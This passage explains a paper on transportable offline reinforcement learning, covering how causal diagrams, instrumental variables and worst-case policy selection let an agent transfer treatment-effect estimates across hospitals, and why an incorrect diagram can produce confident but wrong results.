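*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning* develops this into a general method. An engineer draws a causal diagram and marks which parts may differ between each source and the place where the agent will act. The engineer then uses the rules of causal inference to check whether the effect of an action can be calculated from the parts that stay the same. In the simplest case, a source differs only in how its doctors choose treatments, and the effect of an imposed treatment carries over in full.

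The sources may also be confounded, so the method also needs signs like those above or instrumental variables. An instrumental variable shifts the treatment but is unrelated to the hidden variable, as when a ward happens to run out of one drug. The algorithm estimates the bridge functions for all the sources together, forms a set of plausible solutions, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case across that set. For simple linear models, its shortfall from the best policy again shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the amount of data. The paper covers both single decisions and sequences, and includes supporting numerical experiments.

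Most of the risk is that the diagram could be wrong. If the first hospital's version of A differed from the clinic's and the diagram didn't show it, the formula would still return a number, and more data would only make the agent more confident in that number.

The method is meant for agents that can't experiment, and its pessimism steers them away from actions the sources leave uncertain. But breaking an effect into parts can show which part is missing. If the partner hospital had given A only to severe patients, its records would supply the 50% figure for severe patients but not the 90% figure for mild ones. The clinic could then limit its trial of A to patients the doctors recognise as mild.
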